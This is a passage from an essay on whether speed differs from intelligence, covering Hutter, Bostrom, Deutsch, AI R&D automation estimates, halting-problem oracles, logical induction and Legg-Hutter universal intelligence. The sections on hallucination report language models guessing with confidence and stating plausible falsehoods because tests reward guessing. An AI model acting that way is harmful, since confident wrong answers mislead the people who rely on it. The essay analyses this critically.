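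Bostrom also distinguishes between direct and indirect reach. A system's direct reach is roughly what it can do as it stands, and this differs among the three forms of superintelligence because each suits different tasks. Indirect reach includes what a system could do by first building something else. For example, a speed superintelligence that could not solve a problem itself might spend ten thousand subjective years designing a quality superintelligence that could. Bostrom concludes that all three forms have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually create the others.

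This argument works only for minds already able to design better minds. The fast dog's indirect reach is no greater than its direct reach, because it will never rewire itself. The argument also considers only what a system can eventually do. One system may solve a problem in an afternoon while another with the same indirect reach needs a million years, and someone comparing them at any particular time budget would still find a large difference.

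### What happens when the world speeds up too

All these examples speed up the mind but not the world. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) also considers what happens if both speed up, or if only the world does. To illustrate his cases with numbers, suppose an agent normally takes 100 thinking steps between observations.

If an agent and its world both run ten times faster, the agent still takes 100 steps per observation. It does the same things in the same order, so without an outside clock the speedup has no net effect. Hutter imagines a society of software minds living in a virtual world that speeds up with them. They would notice the change only if they could see the real world, where everything would seem to slow down. People there would look slower, "but not dumber". At ten times the speed, people outside would see ten years of the society's history pass in each calendar year.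 They could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind as the speed increased, until what they saw might look like noise. Such a speed explosion could therefore run its course without anyone, inside or outside, experiencing an intelligence explosion.

If the agent runs ten times faster but its environment does not, it takes 1,000 steps per observation instead of 100. The world then seems slow and uninformative to the agent, but the agent has far more time to think about what it sees, so its decisions seem more intelligent to an outside observer. Hutter suspects that extra thought can extract only so much from limited information, although he finds this less clear. A detective with three clues may solve the case by thinking for a year instead of a day, but not if the clues fit two suspects equally well.

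If only the world runs ten times faster, the agent takes just 10 steps per observation, exactly as if it had slowed down. Hutter compares this to slow colleagues who suddenly start replying quickly, so that you get more done. The agent receives more information for each decision but has less time to think about it, so its decisions, measured by its own clock, become better informed but less well reasoned. To an observer who keeps the world's time, the agent looks less intelligent. The extra information helps only while the agent has enough computing power to process it.

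Dennett had already said that only speed relative to the environment counts. In Hutter's cases, a rise in relative speed can also be a disadvantage, because the mind gets less new information per thought. The emulation waiting 27 years for a teacup would have this problem with most facts about the outside world.

Hutter concludes that it is "non-trivial to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence". He argues that faster hardware does not necessarily mean more intelligence, and that the same seems true of faster software. He asks whether the quicker of two programs is more intelligent if both always give the same outputs for the same inputs, and leaves the question open. However, many AI programs are anytime algorithms, which make better decisions by any given deadline when they run faster. Some level off below the best possible answer, while others reach it in simple, well-defined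 problems. AIXI, a purely theoretical agent, would make optimal decisions in every situation if it had infinite computing power.

Much of the difficulty disappears if we count thinking steps instead of clock time. A speed-up looks like greater intelligence when more thinking time would still improve accuracy, and makes no visible difference when it wouldn't. Hutter's example of the second case is tic-tac-toe, where a program that already plays perfectly cannot play better by running faster. Counting steps doesn't resolve his puzzle about the two programs, because the quicker one may be using a better method, which seems to deserve some credit.

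### Are speed and memory the only differences?

Some people think that Vinge's strong superhumanity is impossible, because minds above a certain level can differ only in speed and memory. They usually argue from universal computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and storage. A person with a pencil, paper and enough patience can also follow the steps of any program. So a person could in principle carry out any computation that a superintelligent machine does, and the machine would be superior only in speed and memory.

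In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch describes people as universal explainers, able in principle to create and understand any explanation that any being could. In his view, a mind could be superhuman only in the weak sense of doing our kind of thinking faster, with more memory and with machines doing the drudgery.

The argument from computation has a gap, because being able to follow a program doesn't mean being able to find it. Someone who works through a chess program by hand, without knowing what the symbols mean, will produce strong moves without learning anything about chess. A universal machine is useful only when it runs the right program. A monkey given the fastest computer imaginable would know that it wanted bananas, but not how to use the computer to get them. Most of us would do better, but we would still be limited by our ability to decide what the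 machine should compute.

One common estimate is that a second of human thought involves up to 10¹⁵ basic operations. A person could in principle reproduce that second by hand, but at one operation per second it would take up to about 32 million years. In practice, being this slow has the same consequences as being unable to do the task at all.

A further reply is that a program can be faster because of its hardware or because of its method. For example, one program might sort a list of a million items by comparing every item with every other, which takes about 10¹² steps. Another might repeatedly split the list and merge the sorted parts, which takes about 20 million steps, so it is 50,000 times faster. On a list a thousand times longer, it would be more than 30 million times faster. Faster hardware would speed up a program by the same factor on both lists. A gain that grows with the size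 of the problem comes from the method, and calling it speed leaves out why one program is better.

Hutter objects that humans are "not faster but more intelligent than dogs", and that dogs are likewise more intelligent than worms. This refutes the view that brains differ only in speed and memory size, but it doesn't refute Deutsch, who thinks that people crossed a threshold other animals have not. His opponents have to show that there is another threshold above us. Hutter says only that he knows of no good argument for placing humans near the top of the scale, while Bostrom appeals to the large difference that particular cognitive abilities make between one human and another. Both are reasons to doubt Deutsch's position, but neither gives an example of a thought that no sped-up person could ever have, and such an example would be hard for us to recognise.

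Deutsch may well be right about what people can eventually understand, but that would show only that the time–accuracy curves of all universal explainers reach the same ceiling given unlimited time. Two minds that approach that ceiling at very different rates would still differ in quality when compared after the same finite number of thinking steps.

### How far repeated attempts can go

A fast mind can make many attempts at a problem while a slow one makes a single attempt. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. The probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

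1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.01 of succeeding, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Someone who saw only the final results would think a mind fast enough to make 300 attempts was far more able than a slow one that made a single attempt and succeeded 1% of the time, although they differ only in speed. More attempts don't help if p is zero, and they may not help enough if p is very small. If p is one in a billion, a million attempts have only about a 0.1% chance of producing a success. Reaching 95% would take about three billion attempts, which is about eight million years at one attempt a day, or eight years for a mind running a million times faster.

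Vinge's question about the dog is partly about p, the dog's chance per day of stumbling on a human insight. If p is minute but above zero, enough speed would eventually produce an insight, but if p is zero, even a billion years would make no difference. We cannot tell which is true by imagining the dog, because a chance of one in 10²⁰ feels the same as zero.

An average value of p can also mislead. Imagine a mind that solves half of all problems with probability 0.02 per attempt and can never solve the other half. Its average success rate per attempt is 0.01, so the formula would predict that it solves 95% of problems within 300 attempts. It would actually solve almost all of the first half and none of the second, so the share solved would level off at 50%. Extra attempts don't help when they all fail for the same reason. Researchers can look for this pattern in language models by drawing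 many answers to the same question.

A fast mind also has to recognise the right answer when it produces one. If it produces 300 candidate answers and can't tell which is right, it has to pick one, and is no better off than if it had made one attempt. Checking a mathematical proof is usually much easier than finding one, though a dog that somehow produced a proof would have no way of recognising it. Checking a diagnosis or a prediction may be as hard as answering the question. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in 10,000. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, about 99% of the accepted answers are right. If the chance is one in a billion, only about one accepted answer in 100,000 is right, so the mind could produce the right answer and still be unable to pick it out.

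More attempts at the same level of insight can make up for lower quality when success is possible and the mind can recognise it. People usually do better than the formula predicts because they learn from their failures, which raises p, the chance that each attempt succeeds. But some minds learn from failure better than others.

### Slow corporations

The thought experiments so far concern single minds on unspecified problems. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland apply a similar comparison to companies that do AI research, to explore how much faster the research would go if machines replaced the researchers. They first consider how much a company would lose if its staff were slower and fewer, then how much it would gain if its staff were faster and more numerous.

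In one thought experiment, three companies have the same total computing power for experiments, measured in years of use of an H100, an Nvidia processor for AI work.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
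| H100 processors | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| H100-years per year of a researcher's work | About 650,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

The last row follows from the others. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people, so they experience 50 years of work in one calendar year.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If losing that much speed, staff and talent slows research so much, they argue, gaining a comparable amount should speed it up about as much. They put the gain for AutomatedCorp at at least roughly tenfold, with a best guess of twentyfold. A reader who thinks SlowCorp would be severely slowed but AutomatedCorp would barely benefit has to explain why more speed stops mattering at the point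 research has reached today. They illustrate this with aliens who are 50 times slower than we are and who, when they imagine researchers 50 times faster than themselves, imagine researchers much like us.

Greenblatt and Lifland consider several reasons why the two comparisons might not mirror each other. Large groups waste more effort than small ones, so they give AutomatedCorp 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp, but SlowCorp a fifth as many. On their assumptions about wasted effort, each change is worth roughly a factor of three. A week may also be an unnaturally short time for people to start and finish anything. Finally, for a farmer with land and water in the right proportions, losing 99% of the water is a disaster, but getting a hundred times more hardly helps. They doubt that AI research resembles the farm, because its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years and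 remained useful.

Readers commenting on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* disputed the starting intuition. One argued that SlowCorp, with 625,000 processors for each researcher and too little time to complete a normal training run, would flounder mainly because current research methods do not suit it. This reader thought the fair comparison would be with a company from a world that had always had few researchers and abundant computing power, but could not form any intuition about such a world. Another thought that progress might depend on the number of experiments at close to the largest scale, which faster researchers could not increase. A third worried that 1,000 research groups working in parallel might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and considered a tenfold gain more likely than a twentyfold one.

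I think the objection about SlowCorp is only partly right, because it weakens the argument from symmetry without giving any reason to expect a small gain. The case also changes speed, numbers and ability together, so it is a poor guide to the effect of speed alone. Still, it shows that Greenblatt and Lifland expect progress to grow much less than the research workforce's speed and size. AutomatedCorp's researchers are 50 times faster, 50 times more numerous and much better than NormalCorp's, but the best guess is only 20 times as much progress. These researchers are in the position of Hutter's sped-up agent, with 2,500 times less computing for experiments per year of thought. All these multipliers are guesses, as Greenblatt and Lifland make clear, and experiments that varied researchers' speed would be better evidence.

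### Clock speed and speed of thought

Claims that a mind could think a million times faster than ours usually start with hardware. Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with microprocessors, which run at about two billion cycles a second. The processor's rate is ten million times higher, and according to *Superintelligence 5* its signals could also travel about two million times faster than those in the brain. These ratios do not by themselves show that a machine could think ten million times faster than a person.

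A processor's faster clock would make it think proportionally faster than a person only if it did as much in one cycle as a brain does each time its neurons fire. A brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once. If a second of thought takes 10¹⁵ operations, a two-gigahertz processor that performed one operation per cycle would need almost six days to complete it. It would think half a million times slower than a person, close to the speed of Dennett's slow twin, even though its clock would run ten million times faster than a neuron fires.

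Processors for AI work do far more in each cycle. Greenblatt and Lifland estimate that a second of human thought takes between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so it would think between one and ten times as fast as a person if it ran the right program. Hutter's 2012 article gives a higher estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, which would put the same processor between a tenth of human speed and human speed. Under either estimate, almost none of the ten-million-fold advantage remains. Adding processors helps only as far as they can share the work without waiting for one another.

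Even the fifty-fold figure for AutomatedCorp includes more than faster thinking. A factor of three comes from working day and night, and some of the rest comes from better coordination and from passing easy tasks to weaker, faster models. Faster thinking therefore accounts for a factor of at most about 17. Greenblatt and Lifland suppose that each such researcher would need about ten H100s.

How fast a system produces words is not a reliable measure of intelligence either. A person who sits silently for an hour and then says one sentence may have done more thinking than a program that filled a hundred pages. *machine learning futures 6* (2016) estimated that the brain computed much faster than the machines of the time but could communicate only a tiny part of its results, while computers could communicate theirs about as fast as they produced them. The comparison of computing power is now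 out of date, but the point about communication still applies.

We can directly compare how fast two systems think when they take the same steps, as a brain and its emulation would. A person and a language model take different steps, so saying that one thinks 50 times faster than the other means only that it finishes certain tasks in a fiftieth of the time. The ratio may be quite different on other tasks, and there is no ratio for a task that one of them can never finish.

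## Oracles that cannot settle on an answer

A speed-up helps only a system that would eventually finish. If an oracle is searching for something that doesn't exist, it will search forever, even if it runs a million times faster. An oracle that never finishes may stay silent, keep revising its answer, or reach a correct answer and keep it without any sign that the answer is final. An oracle that prints "I don't know" also leaves the user without an answer, but it has finished, so the user can stop waiting.

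### Buridan's ass and decisions with a deadline

In a puzzle named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, a hungry ass stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Lamport (1984) extended the puzzle to physical systems in general. He argued that no mechanism can guarantee a choice between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on a continuously varying quantity.

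In Lamport's argument, the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and the ass starts at one of them or somewhere in between. An ass that starts at a bale stays there. Lamport's only assumption is that the ass's position after an hour depends continuously on its starting position, so a tiny change in the start makes only a tiny change in the result. As the starting point moves from 0 to 1, the position after an hour must also go from 0 to 1, passing through every point in between. Some starting points therefore leave the ass between the bales after an hour. The same argument works for a day or a year.

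A simple model shows why an ass between two bales doesn't starve in practice. Suppose each bale is a metre from the midpoint, and the ass's distance from the midpoint doubles every second. An ass that starts a millimetre off centre reaches a bale in about 10 seconds. It takes about 20 seconds from a micrometre and about 30 from a nanometre. Each extra second halves the range of starting points that leave the ass undecided, but that range never shrinks to nothing.

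A few seconds can matter more at a railway crossing without a gate. A driver who arrives early enough crosses before the train, and one who arrives after the train waits for it to pass. By continuity, some arrival time in between leaves the car on the track when the train comes. Lamport imagines this driver starting to cross, hesitating, and switching between brake and accelerator. He says nobody knows whether real accidents happen this way, or whether they would happen once a year or once in an eon.

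The fallback rules people often suggest, such as stopping whenever the driver can't decide, don't solve the problem, because the driver then has to decide whether they can decide, which depends on the same continuous quantity. Tossing a coin has the same problem, because the driver must first judge that the case is close enough to need a toss. Random vibrations don't help either, because they are as likely to push an ass towards the balance point as away from it, though they would stop anyone from keeping the ass undecided on purpose.

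Lamport describes some ways out. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can stop and take as long as necessary to choose a side, which removes the deadline. Someone who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can have half of each, which removes the need to pick only one. Computer engineers instead make failure extremely unlikely. A computer has to decide whether an outside device has signalled for attention, and if the signal is changing when the computer checks, a wire may carry 2.5 volts, halfway between the levels for 0 and 1. The chance that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time, so engineers let it wait a little longer.

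Such indecision is poor evidence of low intelligence, since the argument applies to a light switch as much as to a genius, and the delay occurs when either option would do. Lamport also accepts that no experiment can confirm perfect continuity or an unlimited delay. In practice, the principle predicts that decisions will occasionally take much longer than expected. It does not explain why an oracle might fail to answer a typed mathematics question, because the question arrives as separate letters, not as a continuous quantity.

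### Two oracles for the halting problem

The halting problem gives a different reason for indecision. Suppose two ordinary programs act as oracles that report whether other programs will ever stop. The silent oracle runs a program while searching for a proof that the program will never stop. It prints "stops" if the program stops and "runs for ever" if it finds a proof. If its rules of proof are sound, everything it prints is correct, but it finds no proof for some programs that run for ever, and so never prints an answer for them.

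A better design could not remove all these failures to answer. If some program could always tell correctly whether a program stops, a programmer could write a second program that ran the first on the second's own code and then did the opposite of the answer. The second program would run for ever if the answer was "stops" and stop if the answer was "runs for ever", so either answer would be wrong.

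The revising oracle prints "runs for ever" immediately, then runs the program and changes its answer to "stops" if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once and is eventually right about every program. For example, a program could look for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that there is no such number, but nobody has proved it. If the conjecture is true, the oracle's first answer is correct and final, but nobody can learn this by watching the screen.

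Waiting longer does not solve the problem. One Turing machine with only five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. Larger machines can run far longer, and no program can calculate, for every size of machine, how long to wait before concluding that a machine still running will never stop. If one could, a user could solve the halting problem by waiting that long and treating the answer as final.

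Two papers in the same 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* studied procedures of this kind. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considered procedures that produce an endless series of guesses, and called a problem "solved in the limit" if, from some point on, all the guesses are correct and the same. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, allowed a procedure to "change its mind" any finite number of times and dropped the requirement that anyone can tell when it has finished. Someone who always trusts the latest answer will make only finitely many mistakes, but can never be sure they are over.

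Putnam also asked how many times a procedure needs to change its answer. For the halting problem, once is enough. Deciding whether exactly one of two programs will stop can take two changes, because the answer starts as "no", becomes "yes" when one program stops, and returns to "no" if the other stops too. Deciding whether an odd number of programs on a list will stop can take as many changes as there are programs, so no single limit works for lists of every length.

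Putnam's results imply that trial and error can settle exactly the questions that an ordinary program could answer using Turing's oracle for the halting problem. An ordinary machine can therefore eventually reach the same answers as a machine with this oracle, which is impossible to build, as long as it doesn't have to indicate when its answer is final.

Even this method cannot answer some questions, such as whether a program will stop whatever number you type in. An oracle could try 0, 1, 2 and so on, printing "yes" each time the program stops and "no" while it waits for the next result. It would settle correctly on "no" if the program failed to stop on some number, but it would switch between "yes" and "no" for ever if the program always stopped. Putnam's theorem implies that no other procedure could settle on the right answer in every case.

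To compare what the revising oracle and the silent oracle know, suppose both receive 100 programs, of which 60 eventually stop and 40 run for ever, and the silent oracle eventually finds proofs for 25 of the 40. The revising oracle is right about 40 programs immediately and all 100 in the end, while the silent oracle starts at zero and finishes at 85. The revising oracle's time–accuracy curve dominates the silent oracle's, because at every moment the revising oracle is right about all 40 programs that never stop and every program that has stopped so far.

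Yet the revising oracle provides no more information than the silent one. Anyone with the silent oracle could produce the same answers by treating a blank screen as "runs for ever". Nobody could recover the silent oracle's answers from the revising oracle, because it prints the same words for a program that provably runs for ever and for one that will stop tomorrow. A user of the silent oracle eventually knows that 25 particular programs will never stop, but the revising oracle never establishes this for any program.

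The revising oracle prints "runs for ever" before it has examined the program at all, so this answer need not count as knowledge when it is true, even though the oracle's method is certain to be right in the end. A doctor who tells every patient that they are healthy, and corrects this only when they fall ill, will also be right about all the healthy ones. The curve counts correct answers, whether or not the oracle has grounds for them.

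### Probabilities that settle eventually

An oracle could print a probability instead of choosing between "stops" and "runs for ever". *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a program that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal mathematical language and keeps refining these probabilities. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains the method as a prediction market. Simulated traders buy and sell shares in mathematical statements, and the price of a share serves as the probability that its statement is true.

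The central requirement is, roughly, that no trader can make unlimited profits by using a reasonably fast (polynomial-time) strategy and risking only a finite amount. Suppose the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents. A trader could buy at 40, sell at 60, and repeat forever. The requirement rules this out, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) uses an argument of this kind to show that every price converges.

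The limiting prices are also logically consistent with one another. For example, a statement never has a higher probability than another statement it implies. If the axioms can neither prove nor refute a statement, its probability settles at a value strictly between 0 and 1, so the system never reaches a definite answer.

These probabilities can be useful before there is a proof. According to *Logical Induction*, the program learns to predict patterns of truth and falsehood that a fast program could write down, often long before it could check the individual statements. If a series of statements looks random, it learns to use the overall share that are true as the probability of each one. Once it had learned this, it would give a probability of about one in ten that some very distant digit of π is 7.

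These guarantees hold only in the long run. A trader can make only a finite profit from a finite period of foolish prices, so the requirement would allow a billion days of them before the prices became sensible. A particular program may do much better, but there is no general way to calculate how long to wait. If a program could calculate when every price would be within any chosen distance of its limit, it could also calculate the limits. It could then go through every statement of arithmetic and accept either the statement or its negation, choosing one that had at least a one-in-three chance given everything already accepted. This would produce a consistent and complete list of answers, which Rosser's strengthening of Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

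A user can still read a probability at any moment, which is more useful than having no output. But there is no guarantee of how far a probability of 0.9 today will move by tomorrow.

### When suspending judgement is better

Philosophers have long argued that a good thinker sometimes declines to reach a conclusion. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus recommended suspending judgement when the arguments on each side seem equally strong. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford held that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because the evidence he had gave him no right to believe it was safe. If conclusions need good grounds, a mind that withholds an answer may be reasoning better than one that guesses correctly.

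The usual objection is that action cannot wait. The Stoics complained that a consistent sceptic would be unable to do anything. William James argued more narrowly in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that some choices are forced, because failing to choose also has consequences. He quoted a passage about travellers on a mountain pass in snow and mist, who will freeze if they stand still and may be dashed to pieces if they take the wrong road. James also pointed out that seeking truth and avoiding error are separate aims, since someone who believed nothing would make no errors but would miss every truth.

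The objection is right about action, but it doesn't show that the travellers must believe the road they take is the right one. They can take the more promising road and still think it has only a 40% chance of being right. Similarly, someone can carry an umbrella without believing it will rain. An oracle that reports its uncertainty can therefore help someone who has to act, while a confident guess may lead them to take no precautions.

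Suspending judgement deserves credit only if it responds to the evidence. A machine that answered "I don't know" to every question would never be wrong, but nobody would call it wise. When to stop deliberating is a separate question, because more thought may supply the grounds needed for a judgement. Mathematical models of stopping address this question.

### Giving abstention a score

Whether abstaining is better than guessing depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling the system being tested to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

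p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is above t, so answering is worthwhile only above the stated threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2), and 9 points at t = 0.9.

Suppose two systems take the same 100-question test with t = 0.75.

| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with penalty | Score without penalty |
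|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | −20 | 70 |
| Often abstains | 38 | 2 | 60 | 32 | 38 |

With no penalty, the system that always answers wins easily. With the penalty, it does worse than a system that abstains on every question. The two switch ranks at a threshold of about 0.53, so the ranking depends on how heavily errors are penalized, just as the ranking of a fast system and a slow one depends on how much time they are given. The threshold reflects how someone will use the answers. A quiz player can reasonably guess at 30% confidence, but an engineer stating the safe load of a lift should not.

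The same penalty changes the comparison between the halting oracles. If silence counts as abstention, the silent oracle starts with 0 points and the revising oracle with −140, because 60 of its 100 initial answers are wrong. The revising oracle takes the lead only once 47 of the 60 programs that eventually stop have done so. It finishes with 100 points, and the silent oracle finishes with 85.

A confidence threshold also turns a continuous quantity into a discrete choice, so Buridan's Principle applies to it. When confidence is very close to t, answering and abstaining have almost the same expected score, so the system loses little by choosing either one, provided that it chooses in time.

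### How tests of language models reward guessing

Most tests of language models don't penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps to explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence. They asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random guess has roughly a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" scores zero, so a model trained to maximise its score should always guess.

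The paper proves that on any test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never a system's best choice, whatever it believes about the correct answer. The researchers examined ten popular tests and found that nine scored answers this way, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth offered partial credit, but might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented facts.

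Extra computing time does not remove the incentive to guess. A model that can search the web or reason for longer will know more, but guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever it remains unsure. The paper also considers requests to decrypt a message, a task that may be too hard for any computer to finish in a reasonable time. A slow oracle might eventually manage it, but a system that has to answer now should say "I don't know."

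In a later article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how the scoring affects an attempt to reduce errors, using 4,326 factual questions and four leading models from 2025. In that attempt, each model answered a question twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained.

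For GPT-5, the check cut wrong answers from about 44% to about 14%, but it also lowered the share of correct answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a one-point penalty for each error, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models also became less accurate but scored better when errors carried a penalty.

The researchers then told the models the scoring rules. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues note that this shows strong overconfidence. They also compared two smaller models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. On the ordinary test, o4-mini was slightly more accurate, although it answered more than three-quarters of the questions wrongly, while GPT-5-mini often abstained.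 When the instructions explained the scoring, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini. Its lower score on the ordinary test was partly due to its abstentions.

These results show that the choice of score can make a useful remedy look harmful. They don't show how much existing tests have caused models to guess, because the researchers didn't train the same model under different scoring rules. The researchers also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that the categories "right", "wrong" and "abstained" leave out answers such as "I would guess…".

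Current models use hedges poorly, so a hedge of that kind may be a worse compromise than it seems. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so a hedge is some evidence that an answer is wrong, but the absence of one is little reassurance. When a question left out necessary context, the models usually answered as if the question were complete. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers stated an assumption or mentioned what was missing.

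Other papers accept the argument about incentives but look for further causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so their ratings also reward guessing. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* describes guessing as the natural result of training and says the more interesting fact is that models ever stop. In its account, models begin by guessing all the time, and companies train them to guess less before release.

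Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield raises a more practical objection in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, published by Live Science and Stuff. Xing accepts that penalties would discourage guessing but worries about the effect on users' experience. Companies may therefore resist the change, but that doesn't make a guess any more reliable. Xing also points out that deciding whether an answer is certain enough takes more computation than guessing. Cheaper hardware would make both less expensive, but checking would still cost more. The check in the 2026 experiment needed two answers and a comparison for every question, so a model that used it would do more than twice the work and still sometimes reply "I don't know".

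## Formal definitions of intelligence and the place of time

A penalty for wrong answers can change which of two systems does better on the same questions. A formal definition of intelligence also has to specify which tasks count, how much each one counts, and whether being slow lowers a system's score, which it does not in the best-known definition.

### Universal intelligence and AIXI

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter surveyed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers, then set out to formalise it as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. An environment is anything that takes an agent's actions and returns observations and numerical rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the rounds, while guessing at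 random wins a third.

Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
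- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so a 30-bit environment counts about a thousandth as much as a 20-bit one. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to favour agents that try simple explanations first. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess.

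The formula does account for how many turns an agent takes to learn, because an agent that learns in fewer turns collects more reward. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn with one that explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1.0. After 100 turns the totals are about 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at turn 640 and leads after that. Which agent is better therefore depends on how much early reward matters. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in each environment, so each environment has its own exchange rate between early and late reward and they don't have to choose a single rate for all of them.

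But a turn has no fixed length. The environment waits for each action, so it makes no difference whether the agent takes a second or a century to choose. Two agents with the same rule π have the same V in every environment, and so the same Υ. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* points out that this holds even if one of them needs infinitely more computation and would never act in practice.

Under the formal definition, the agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. At each turn, AIXI considers every environment that fits its history so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer program can do this exactly, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

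Legg and Veness (2011) turned the formula into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated random programs in a very simple programming language and used them as environments. Because of the halting problem, they could not identify every program that would never stop, so they discarded any that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn. They remark that in practice a program that never halts differs little from one that runs for too long.

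The researchers limited the environments in this way, but the score did not penalize an agent for its own computation. One agent, MC-AIXI, approximates AIXI by simulating possible futures before each action, and its score rose consistently as the researchers let it run more simulations. The extra thinking time raised its score only by improving its actions. MC-AIXI also learned slowly. It had the highest score when each trial lasted 100,000 turns but not in shorter trials, so two agents' curves can cross even when the tester counts turns instead of seconds.

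### "Superfluous, or wrong"

Legg and Hutter considered adding resource limits to their definition and rejected the idea as "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited computing power is an unavoidable fact about the world, they argue, a definition of intelligence does not need to mention it. If it is avoidable, someone might discover a vastly more powerful way of computing, and it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent just because they had so much power.

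The claim that limits are superfluous is unconvincing because limits don't affect every agent equally. A definition of a good runner need not mention gravity, because every runner faces the same gravity, but agents differ greatly in how much time they need. The formula doesn't reflect this difference, because V is the reward an agent would collect if the environment always waited. Dennett's slow twin therefore has the same score as the fast one. Excluding agents that nobody could build would remove AIXI from the comparison, but the twins would still have the same score.

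*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) makes the stronger claim that limits would be wrong, because a definition should not depend on what computers can manage today. The claim is an objection to a definition by W. D. Smith, who allowed only problems in the class P, roughly those that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If a breakthrough let agents solve some harder problems too, those agents would surely be more intelligent, but Smith's test could not show it because it would not include those problems.

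Legg and Hutter also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. They say we would not call the rat more intelligent than the person merely because it had a smaller brain. That seems right, but people may judge time differently from brain size. If one chess player takes a minute to find moves that take another an hour, most people would call the quicker one the better player. They probably expect the quicker player to find even better moves with a whole hour, which would be a difference in ability. People are much less tempted to judge this way in a game like Hutter's tic-tac-toe, where extra time wouldn't help.

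The examples of the rat and the powerful computer are therefore good reasons not to make scarce resources a requirement for intelligence. They are weaker reasons against comparing two agents under the same time limit, because agents in such a comparison aren't credited for having small brains or penalized for having large ones. An agent with a powerful computer gets more done before the limit.

### Definitions that include limits

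*Universal Intelligence* quotes other researchers who make limits part of the definition. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon required behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings "within some limits of speed and complexity". The inventor Ray Kurzweil called intelligence the ability to "use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals". The AI researcher Pei Wang defined it as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources.

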